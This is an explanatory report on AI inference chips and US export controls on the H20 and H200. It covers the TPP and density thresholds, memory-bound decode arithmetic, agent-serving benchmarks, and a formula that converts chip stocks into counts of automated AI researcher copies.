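# Inference chips, automated AI researchers and the debates over exporting the H20 and H200 to China

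## What are inference chips, and how does the United States control their export?

Inference chips are processors that are good at running trained AI models, which is a different task from training them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI processors to China, and in 2025 and 2026 it changed its policy more than once on two chips, the H20 and the H200, both designed by the American company Nvidia. Part of the debate over those chips is whether, if AI systems come to do AI research, a country's stock of inference chips will determine the size of its research workforce. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, whereas a trained model can run in as many copies as the available chips can hold. On the simplest version of the argument, exporting chips therefore amounts to exporting researchers. This version omits, among other things,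 that research also requires chips for experiments and that more researchers may not bring proportionally more results.

### Training, inference and agents

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets or adjusts the parameters. Roughly, the developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results, so slow links between them can delay the whole run.

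Inference is running a trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters. The model processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It first reads the input (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode), with each new token depending on all the earlier ones.

An AI agent is a model running in a loop. The model writes tokens, some of which instruct a computer to do something, such as open a file or run a program. The software around the model carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. An agent that works for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a single question. A researcher copy is one running instance of a model doing AI research in this way, and it takes up part of a chip's memory and time for as long as it works. Research done this way therefore depends on inference compute,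 the chip capacity available for running models.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that campaigned in April 2025 for an end to H20 sales, argued that inference now matters for developing models as well as for running them. Until recently, people could reasonably treat it as a less important step that came after training. Developers now use inference to write synthetic training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they spend more computation on each one. The institute was arguing for a policy, but this description of how developers work doesn't depend on the policy being right.

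### Why the same chip usually does both jobs

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, across huge tables of numbers. A chip built for this arithmetic can do either job, and manufacturers sell such chips for both. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, a product guide to a server board with eight H200s, advertises the board for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose) and inference. "Inference chip" is therefore a relative term for a chip that runs models better than its training performance would suggest, though it can also be used for training.

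Whether a chip is better suited to training or inference depends largely on the balance between its processor and its memory. Processing speed is the number of operations the chip can perform each second. Memory capacity is how much data, including the model's parameters, the chip can store for quick access. Memory bandwidth is how much data it can move between memory and processor each second. AI processors get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and package beside the processor. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and can move 4.8 terabytes a second, enough to read its entire memory about 34 times every second.

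Training tends to keep the arithmetic units busy, so processing speed matters a lot for it. During decode, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token it writes, and it does little arithmetic with each one. The processor spends much of that time waiting for data, so extra memory bandwidth helps more than a faster processor would.

Nvidia's comparison of the H200 with the older H100 gives a rough idea of how much extra memory speeds up inference. Both chips use the same basic Hopper design, and the difference Nvidia advertises is memory. According to Nvidia, the H200 has nearly twice the H100's memory capacity and 1.4 times its bandwidth, and it ran Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast. These are the seller's own figures, which Nvidia marked as preliminary, and they come from a test that gave the H200 batches of 32 requests and the H100 batches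 of 8. The difference in batch size is partly justified, since the larger memory makes room for the larger batch, but it means the gain depends on having plenty of requests to serve at once.

The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits, is much more specialized for inference. The Institute for Progress reports that it is not particularly fast at training but outperforms the H100 by 20% at inference. The institute also reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, may have trained its model Hunyuan-Large on H20s, which suggests that an inference chip can still train a large model.

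### How BIS controls a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It lists controlled goods under numbered entries, and the entry for AI processors is 3A090. A seller needs a licence to ship a chip that falls within this entry to any destination the entry covers. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS also controls certain goods that foreign plants make with American technology or software (summarised in Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*). Without such rules, the controls would do little to restrict Nvidia, whose chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan.

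BIS created entry 3A090 in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the reasons as China's military modernisation, the design and testing of weapons (including nuclear weapons) and surveillance.

How tightly a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the review policy that goes with it. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. BIS adopted that policy in 2022 for sales of these chips to China. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its particulars without presuming refusal, but they can still turn it down. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review, on conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year,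 because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal.

End-use rules work separately from the list of restricted chips. They require a licence based on what the buyer will do with the goods, so they can cover chips that are too slow for entry 3A090. Since 2022, a seller has needed a licence to send data-centre chips to China if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer. According to KPMG, the rules define a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would meet this definition.

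According to Berkeley Lab, "knows" in these regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. It adds that BIS may infer this awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out, for example by asking no questions about a suspiciously large order.

Under the 2022 rule, BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence to send a given item to a given customer, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be put to a prohibited use or diverted to one. BIS may give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Lawyers call the notice an "is-informed" letter. It requires no new regulation, so BIS can act within days, and it binds only the company that receives it. The government used this power on the H20 in April 2025. The Institute for Progress distinguishes it from a milder "red flag" letter, which directs a company to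 investigate a doubtful order. A red flag letter does not stop the sale, though the company would struggle to claim ignorance later.

### Total processing performance and performance density

To decide which chips belong in entry 3A090, BIS needs a measure of how powerful a chip is. Since 2023 the main one has been total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the definition:

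TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Datasheets normally count that way already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

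Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and a chip will typically do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts both on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's modes yield different values, the highest one counts.

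For the H200, Lenovo Press lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figure, 990 trillion, gives 15,840, the same result apart from rounding. Using the 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations advertised on Nvidia's H200 page would double the result, because that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the "dense" rate, without such skipping. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence regardless of its other properties, but below the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review.

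TPP does not account for memory, a point critics of the controls have emphasized. BIS restricts HBM sold separately, but that restriction does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor.

The companion measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon (strictly, the part made with three-dimensional transistors). A chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 270 square millimetres has a density of about 5.9. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.

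### The thresholds of October 2022 and October 2023

Under the original rule, a chip needed a licence only if it both reached the processing power that is now a TPP of 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rule by slowing a chip's connections without reducing its processing power, and Nvidia did so within weeks. Its A800 was a version of the A100 with the transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. In November 2022, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* described it as the first reported attempt by an American company to make an advanced processor for China under the new rules. Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. The H800 was a similar modification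 of the H100. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese firms could buy it for nearly seven months, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s.

BIS rewrote the tests in October 2023, effective 17 November. It dropped the connection-speed test, as the National Law Review noted, and that change alone brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, because Nvidia had left their processing power above the threshold. Entry 3A090 now has two tiers. The upper tier covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

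The density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If a designer cut a chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three, each piece would have a TPP of only 1,600 and would pass a test of processing power alone, but it would be as dense as the original and so would fail the density test. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the presumption of denial to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

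Export Compliance Daily quoted BIS as saying it widened the controls because chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Under the new thresholds, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays out of both tiers if its density is below 3.2, which means spreading its logic over more than about 750 square millimetres of silicon (2,400 divided by 3.2). Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within these limits, and since neither threshold covers memory, it could give the chip as much memory bandwidth as it liked.

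## What decides how many AI agents one chip can run?

The H20 has a slow processor and fast memory. How well it runs agents depends on which of the two limits the speed of a request, and that changes partway through the request. The example below uses a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, which take up 70 gigabytes of memory.

### Prefill and decode

During prefill the whole input is available, so the chip can process its tokens in parallel. It fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it on thousands of tokens, which makes processing speed the main limit. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations for this model. The H20 peaks at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so they can process at most about 2,100 and 14,100 input tokens a second. An input of 142,000 tokens, a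 typical length for a coding agent, would take the H20 at least 67 seconds and the H100 at least 10.

During decode, the chip has to fetch all 70 gigabytes for every token. On an H20, which moves 4.0 terabytes a second, each fetch takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about half a millisecond. Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, a guest post in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that processors typically reach only about 10% of their peak speed while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training.

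Large operators often run prefill and decode on separate machines. On shared machines, new inputs arriving for prefill keep interrupting answers halfway through decode, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a post by the developers of the serving program SGLang. Separation avoids this and also lets an operator put each stage on the chips that suit it.

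### The key-value cache and batching

To choose the next token, a model compares the current position with all the earlier ones. Each layer does this with two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them at every step would be very wasteful, so the software keeps them in the chip's memory in a key-value cache, which grows with every token read or written.

Llama 2 70B, the model in Nvidia's test of the H200, caches 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, or about 0.33 megabytes per token at two bytes a number. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache, and an agent with 142,000 tokens of context needs about 46. After loading 70 gigabytes of parameters, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, a standard H20 has 26 and an H200 has 71. With this model, then, only the H200 has room for such an agent's cache, and only for one.

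Short requests leave room for batching, which means advancing several requests in the same step. The chip reads the parameters once per step however many requests share it, though it also has to read each request's cache. The ceiling on decode is therefore:

steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (parameters + cache of every request in the batch)

A larger batch makes each step a little slower but produces many more tokens, so total output rises while each user waits longer per token. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, runs different batch sizes on its H20s for different customers. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its service for the model DeepSeek-R1. The slowest service level allows up to 70 milliseconds per token and runs 48 requests on each decode chip, producing 714 tokens a second in total, or about 15 per request. The fastest allows up to 30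 milliseconds and runs 12 requests, producing 423 tokens a second in total, or about 35 per request.

The trade-off between speed per user and output per chip gets much worse at the extremes. *InferenceX Articles*, by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that runs a public inference benchmark, describes one set-up where raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output per chip from about 5,900 to 200. An agent that works unattended for hours can usually accept the slow end, where tokens are cheapest. The number of agents one chip can run therefore depends on how fast each agent has to run.

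### Six chips compared

The last column of this table applies the formula to the 70-gigabyte model, ignoring the cache.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Price | Decode steps per second, 70 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | about $11,500 | 57 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | — | 48 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | rents at $2.82 an hour | 69 |
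| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 27,000 | 144 | about 4.0 | about 900 | about half a B300 | 57 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | rents at $5.16 an hour | 114 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 | — | about 12% below an H200 | 46 |

The H20's specifications come from Zhang and colleagues. The prices and the comparison behind the Huawei row come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP lists rents for eight-chip servers, so the table divides them by eight. The B300 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, and the B30A is a half-size version for China that President Trump declined to release in 2025. TweakTown expected the B30A to have half of everything on the B300 (*NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*). The remaining specifications come from the manufacturers.

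The H20's TPP is 32 points under the 2,400 threshold. Its links run at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's, compared with 400 for the H800. There is also a 141-gigabyte version of the H20. Engineers who compared it with the B300 reported that the B300 has 1.67 times its memory bandwidth, which implies that this H20 has about 4.8 terabytes a second, the same as an H200.

In this table, TPP is a poor predictor of decode speed. The B30A has more than eleven times the H20's TPP but the same decode ceiling.

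Real systems can run much slower than their bandwidth allows. SemiAnalysis calculated that an eight-chip server of B200s, an earlier Blackwell chip, has the bandwidth to give one user about 3,000 tokens a second on the model GLM-5, but the fastest result from ordinary serving software in its tests was 256. Most of the gap comes from delays in starting and synchronizing thousands of small programs on the chip. Software quality also matters. The Ascend 910C's bandwidth is within 5% of the H100's, but Somala reports that DeepSeek got only 60% of the H100's inference performance from it, even after targeted optimization.

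The ceiling also applies to steps, not tokens, and one step can produce several tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single step, using processor capacity that would otherwise sit idle. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that Ant Group engineers used this method on H20s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and raised the output for a single request from about 38 tokens a second to between 148 and 174.

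### Where the 20% claim comes from

Memory bandwidth alone would make the H20 about 20% faster than the H100 (57 / 48 ≈ 1.19). The Institute for Progress used this figure in its April 2025 campaign. Somala gives a fuller comparison, in which the H20 has 20% higher peak output and 25% less delay between tokens at small batch sizes.

The earliest source appears to be *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Nishball and Xie from 9 November 2023, which described one of Nvidia's new chips for China as over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Nvidia had samples then but hadn't begun mass production, so the figure was probably calculated from the specifications, not measured on working servers. The public part of the article doesn't give the model, batch size or input length.

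The claim is plausible for a model that fits on one chip and serves few requests at a time. It can even understate the H20's advantage. With Llama 2 70B loaded, an H20 has room for 19 requests of 4,000 tokens each, while an H100 has room for 7. Both chips would then run about 42 steps a second, so the H20 would produce about 2.7 times as many tokens. The gap is this large because the model almost fills the H100's memory, and it would shrink with a smaller model.

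By December 2025 IFP had become more careful. Its report on the H200 describes the H20 as highly competitive on price for some inference workloads, but notes that its processing power is much weaker.

### Why large models reverse the comparison

Most of the strongest open models are mixture-of-experts models. They divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of these for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. This reduces how much memory the system has to read for each token, but it still has to store all the parameters, which don't fit on one chip.

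DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025 also use multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Somala says this shrinks the cache by over 90%. With so little to read from memory, an operator can run much larger batches, and processing speed becomes the limit again. Somala, who wants the H20 banned, accepts that this widens the lead of the most powerful chips for short and medium inputs.

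With 4,096 input tokens, Zhang and colleagues measured 16,500 input tokens a second on a server of eight H20s doing prefill and 5,700 output tokens a second on one doing decode. The SGLang developers measured 50,302 and 17,373 on servers of eight H100s running DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as the model Zhang's team used. So the H100 was about three times as fast at both stages, even though the H20 should be faster at decode.

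The comparison is imperfect because the H100 team simulated one feature of the decode test, its chips worked in larger groups, and Ant Group was keeping to a limit on delay. But correcting for these differences seems unlikely to turn a threefold deficit into a 20% lead. Zhang and colleagues also saw the limit move from memory to processor on the H20 itself as it handled more requests. More aggressive speculative decoding raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second for a single request, but lowered it from 675 to 554 with 32 requests.

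Links between chips matter because a token's data has to travel to whichever chip holds the experts it needs. Within a server it travels over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and between servers over a slower network. An H20 server has half as many cards for that network as an H800 server. Zhang and colleagues tried spreading the experts over 16 H20s and over 32. About half of the traffic stayed on NVLink with 16 chips, and a quarter did with 32. At 32 requests per chip, the 16-chip group produced 675 tokens a second per chip and the 32-chip group produced 585. At 8 requests per chip, the 32-chip group was slightly faster, at 293 tokens a second per chip against 278, because each chip had fewer experts to read.

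The H20 does best when serving a single request. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LMSYS reports 271 tokens a second from eight of the 141-gigabyte H20s serving one user, against 383.7 on the B300. The B300 is only 1.42 times as fast in this test, although it has 45.6 times the peak processing speed in the number formats used.

### What agents add

A coding agent sends its whole history back to the model every time it acts. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called AgentX from recordings of real coding sessions. According to vLLM (2026), the project behind another widely used serving program, the median session in AgentX has 43 turns, and the median turn has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. In 44% of sessions, the agent starts at least one subagent, a helper with its own fresh context.

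In this traffic, each turn repeats almost everything from the turn before, so a server that has kept the cache only has to process what is new. In AgentX, more than 96% of the input can come from the cache. Without a stored cache, an H20 would handle this traffic very poorly, because nearly all of the work would be prefill.

Ant Group's measurements allow a rough estimate of the work left after caching. On inputs of about 128,000 tokens, 16 H20s read 16,430 tokens a second in prefill, or about 1,030 per chip. In decode, with 16 such requests on each chip, an H20 wrote 488 tokens a second. A median AgentX turn with 96% of its input cached leaves about 5,700 tokens to read and 444 to write. One chip would need about 5.5 seconds for prefill and 0.9 for decode, so prefill, the H20's weak side, still takes most of the time. SemiAnalysis puts the best achievable median hit rate at 99.2%, which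 would cut prefill to 1.1 seconds. One H20 could then handle about 1,800 turns an hour, compared with 560 at 96%. These estimates come from multiplying medians together and applying throughput measured on long inputs to short additions, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

An agent's cached history takes up memory while the agent waits for a program to finish. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a server of eight B300s ran 384 sessions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at once, or 48 per chip, and found 91% of the input it needed in its high-bandwidth memory. A server of eight B200s, with two-thirds of the memory, ran 196 sessions. It found only 73% of its input there and fetched nearly 20% more from its ordinary memory, which is larger and much slower. The B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, and dividing that by the length of an agent's history gives a fair first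 estimate of how many agents it can hold.

Software can fit much more into this memory. The H20 can't calculate in 4-bit numbers, but Ant Group's engineers stored DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts at 4 bits and did the arithmetic at 8. Together with a more compact cache, this let a group of 32 H20s hold 3.88 times as many tokens. With a million-token context, the number of requests per chip rose from one to four.

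Multi-head latent attention saves work in decode but adds some in prefill, according to SemiAnalysis. That tradeoff is good for chatbots that write long answers but poor for agents that mostly read. Most leading open models have since moved to other ways of shrinking the cache.

### Nvidia's 30-fold claim for Blackwell

Nvidia has advertised the GB200, a system that joins 72 Blackwell chips with NVLink, as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference. If that were the typical gap, selling H200s to China would matter much less. IFP, which opposed the sale, argues that the figure combines a best case for Blackwell with a worst case for the H200, and divides it by three factors:

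- 2 for number formats. The GB200 performs 10,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8, and in late 2025 few developers could use the 4-bit speed at scale.
- 3.5 for links. Nvidia tested a large mixture-of-experts model at high speed per user, where an H200 loses efficiency once the model spreads beyond the eight chips that NVLink joins.
- 2.5 for price, since Blackwell chips cost more.

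Together these make 17.5, and 30 divided by 17.5 is about 1.7. On this account, a dollar spent on Blackwell buys about 1.7 times as much inference as one spent on H200s.

The links factor is the weakest step because it assumes that the buyer can join far more than eight H200s with NVLink. Nvidia once marketed a system that did this with 256 chips but doesn't appear to sell it now, and IFP only speculates that Chinese engineers could rebuild something similar. If they can't, IFP's industry contacts estimate the H200's disadvantage per dollar at 2.5 to 5 times for large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds. Dense models and small mixture-of-experts models lose little or nothing.

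IFP also shows that the gap nearly disappears at very low speed. When each user gets four tokens a second, the advantage Nvidia reports falls from 30 times to 5, and after corrections for number format and price the two chips are level. An unattended agent could work at that speed, though it would need almost two minutes to write an AgentX reply of median length.

The price factor of 2.5 also looks high. IFP supports its estimate of a 1.7-times advantage with another Nvidia result, in which a B200 without the large NVLink network outperformed an H200 by 4.3 times, and divides that by the price factor. But IFP's own list shows a B200 server renting for $35.40 and an H200 server for $22.58, a ratio of about 1.6, which would make the advantage 2.7 times. Rents may not be proportional to purchase prices, but the estimate clearly depends on which is used.

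An independent measurement is closer to IFP's figure. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 output tokens a second per GB200 chip on DeepSeek's models, 4.8 times its H100 result. At IFP's price ratio, the GB200 produces 1.9 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100. The test used inputs of only 2,000 tokens, and long inputs cut output drastically on any chip. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), the newer GB300 produced at most 226 tokens a second per chip with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

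### The agent benchmarks of 2026

IFP made its estimate before anyone had published a benchmark of agent traffic. One such benchmark, AgentX, now partly supports the estimate. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 could serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a small number of agents at a cost competitive with the B200. With many agents, it ran out of high-bandwidth memory, and falling back on ordinary memory made the delays unreasonable. The H200 also performed poorly on Kimi K3, a Chinese model of 2.8 trillion parameters, partly because nobody had tuned the software for Hopper chips like the H200. On a smaller model, Qwen3.5, the B300 delivered 12 times as much per dollar as the H100.

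Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, runs a benchmark called *AA-AgentPerf* that replays coding sessions with shorter inputs, about 27,000 tokens on average. It counts how many agents a system can run while keeping each above a set speed. Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) lists results at the lowest speed level of 2,594 agents per megawatt for the H200, 21,053 for the B300 and 61,354 for the GB300. Forkast gives the GB300 91,507 at what seems to be the same level, so the exact numbers are uncertain. An H200 draws at most 700 watts, so Vaughan's figure works out to fewer than two agents per chip.

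The B300 can run about eight times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. After adjusting for the two servers' maximum power and rents, both from IFP's list, the B300 can run roughly six or seven times as many per dollar, somewhat above the top of IFP's range. Nvidia claims that the GB300 can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at the benchmark's fastest level.

AA-AgentPerf probably overstates the gap. Artificial Analysis discloses that Nvidia submitted the tuned configurations for the B300 and GB300, while Artificial Analysis staff built the one for the H200. Tuning can greatly increase output. PyTorch reports that between April and June 2026, better software and multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, raised output on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip, on the same GB300 hardware and at the same speed per user. Ant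 Group more than doubled the H20's output by similar means. A Chinese company with thousands of H200s would have a strong incentive to do the same, so the published H200 results probably understate the output it would get.

Together, the benchmarks make IFP's 1.7 look too low for agents running large models, while its upper figure of 5 looks about right or slightly low. For a few agents at a time, or for models small enough to fit on one server, near parity per dollar is still plausible.

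### Chips built only for inference

A few companies sell processors designed for inference alone. SemiAnalysis describes those from Cerebras and SambaNova, as well as Groq's LPU, which Nvidia now sells. Cerebras and Groq rely on large amounts of memory on the processor, and SambaNova combines such memory with conventional kinds. The Cerebras CS-3 uses a whole silicon wafer as one processor and moves 21,000 terabytes a second, over 4,000 times the H200's bandwidth. But it has only 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, too little for the 70-gigabyte example model.

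These machines answer a single user extremely fast, but they're an expensive way to produce tokens in bulk. Software can now bring graphics chips part of the way to that speed. TileRT, a program that keeps the whole decode process running on the chip without restarts, reached 340 tokens a second for a single user on eight B200s, compared with 181 for the best conventional result. It served only one request at a time, however, and the GB300 produced about 50% more total output per chip while giving each of 12 users 154 tokens a second.

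Someone running thousands of unattended agents would normally choose the GB300's settings. SemiAnalysis also points out that owners of general-purpose chips can move them between prefill, bulk decode and fast decode from hour to hour, while buyers of specialized hardware have to guess the right mix when they order.

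## How does inference compute become a number of AI researchers?

A server has room for a limited number of agents. If the agents do AI research, the number that fit is a first estimate of how many AI researchers the server can hold. The same count across a whole country's chips gives an estimate of its AI research workforce. The argument for restricting inference chips on these grounds has four steps:

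1. AI systems can do useful AI research.
2. Running another copy of a trained model takes only chips, so births, schooling and visas don't limit the number of copies.
3. A country's stock of inference chips therefore limits the size of its AI research workforce.
4. More researchers improve models faster, and better models make better researchers, so a country that starts with more chips may pull further ahead.

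### How well the steps hold up

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from the companies that build the systems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions.

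Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, claims that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that when Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that Claude did none of the measured work without a human. Public tests also provide some evidence. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and checks whether it can reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. However, reproducing a paper is much easier than coming up with the idea for one.

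Copying a model is easy, as the second step states, but the copies are only as good as the model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that calls for tighter export controls, cites estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of China's best. If so, the same chips would run weaker AI researchers in China than in the United States.

The third step is weaker. Chips limit the workforce only if people want to run more agents than the chips can hold. The investor Tunguz notes that OpenAI's median researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 by mid-August. OpenAI almost certainly didn't have forty times as many chips by then, so something else, probably the agents' usefulness, limited their use in March. Chips may well become the limit soon. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity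 to run a given model grows 3.4 times a year while demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year. Epoch AI expects the shortage to be worst for agents with long inputs.

A country's researchers can also use chips abroad. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research, and that some use American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. A count of the chips in China would miss the copies of AI researchers running elsewhere.

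The fourth step depends on whether more researchers produce proportionally more research, which is a separate question from how many copies the chips can hold.

### Who makes the argument

Somala makes this argument most strongly. He wrote in 2025 that more inference capacity lets more automated researchers work in parallel and so "directly increases the rate of AI innovation". In his account, even a small early advantage can compound into a "potentially decisive" lead. He acknowledges that the agents also need training compute to run the experiments they propose, but he leaves this out of his conclusion.

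IFP was more careful in December 2025. It wrote that a strong lead in total inference compute "could be the key" to a larger lead in AI capabilities, to the extent that developers come to use AI to speed up AI research. This claim is one sentence near the end of a long report, which is mostly about more familiar benefits of chips, such as training larger models and serving more customers.

Anthropic's version, from May 2026, is about compute in general. It argues that more compute lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as models do more of the research and help build their successors. The point about experiments doesn't depend on being able to count researcher copies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, because it competes with the Chinese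 developers whose supply of chips it wants to restrict, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The formula

The number of copies that a stock of chips can run is:

copies = chips × share × utilisation × (tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy)

- The share is the fraction of the chips that the owner gives to running research agents. The rest go to customers, training and experiments. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, guesses 4% for a leading AI company in 2026 and 6% in 2027. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and Dean calls this part of it "a best guess not an informed forecast".
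- Utilisation is the fraction of the time that those chips have a full load of work. DeepSeek's public service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average over one day in February 2025, or 82%.
- Tokens per second per chip means output tokens, averaged over all the chips, including those that only do prefill.
- Tokens per second per copy is how fast each agent writes. DeepSeek gave its users 20 to 22, Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35, and Dean's forecast for early 2027 has 230.

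The last two terms have to come from the same test. A chip produces less total output when it serves each user faster, so combining the best throughput from one test with the best speed from another gives a number of copies that no chip could run.

### DeepSeek's figure and 3.7 million researchers

In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that each eight-H800 server in its service handled 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens a second. That is 1,850 output tokens a second per chip, enough to run 37 copies of an AI researcher at 50 tokens a second each. On this calculation, 100,000 chips would run 3.7 million researchers.

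The throughput figure of 14,800 is credible. LMSYS reported 22,300 output tokens a second per server with inputs of 2,000 tokens, though it used H100s, which have faster links than H800s. The problem is what the 14,800 figure measures.

DeepSeek's rate of 14,800 tokens a second per server covers only the servers doing decode. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a cloud company's copy of DeepSeek's description, says DeepSeek reached the rate "during decoding". DeepSeek's totals for the day confirm this. Writing 168 billion tokens at that rate would take about 131 servers, and processing 608 billion tokens of input at 73,700 a second would take about 95. Together that is about 227 servers, almost exactly the average number in use. So about 42% of the fleet was doing prefill, and output across the whole fleet was about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. This lowers the estimate from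 3.7 million copies to 2.1 million.

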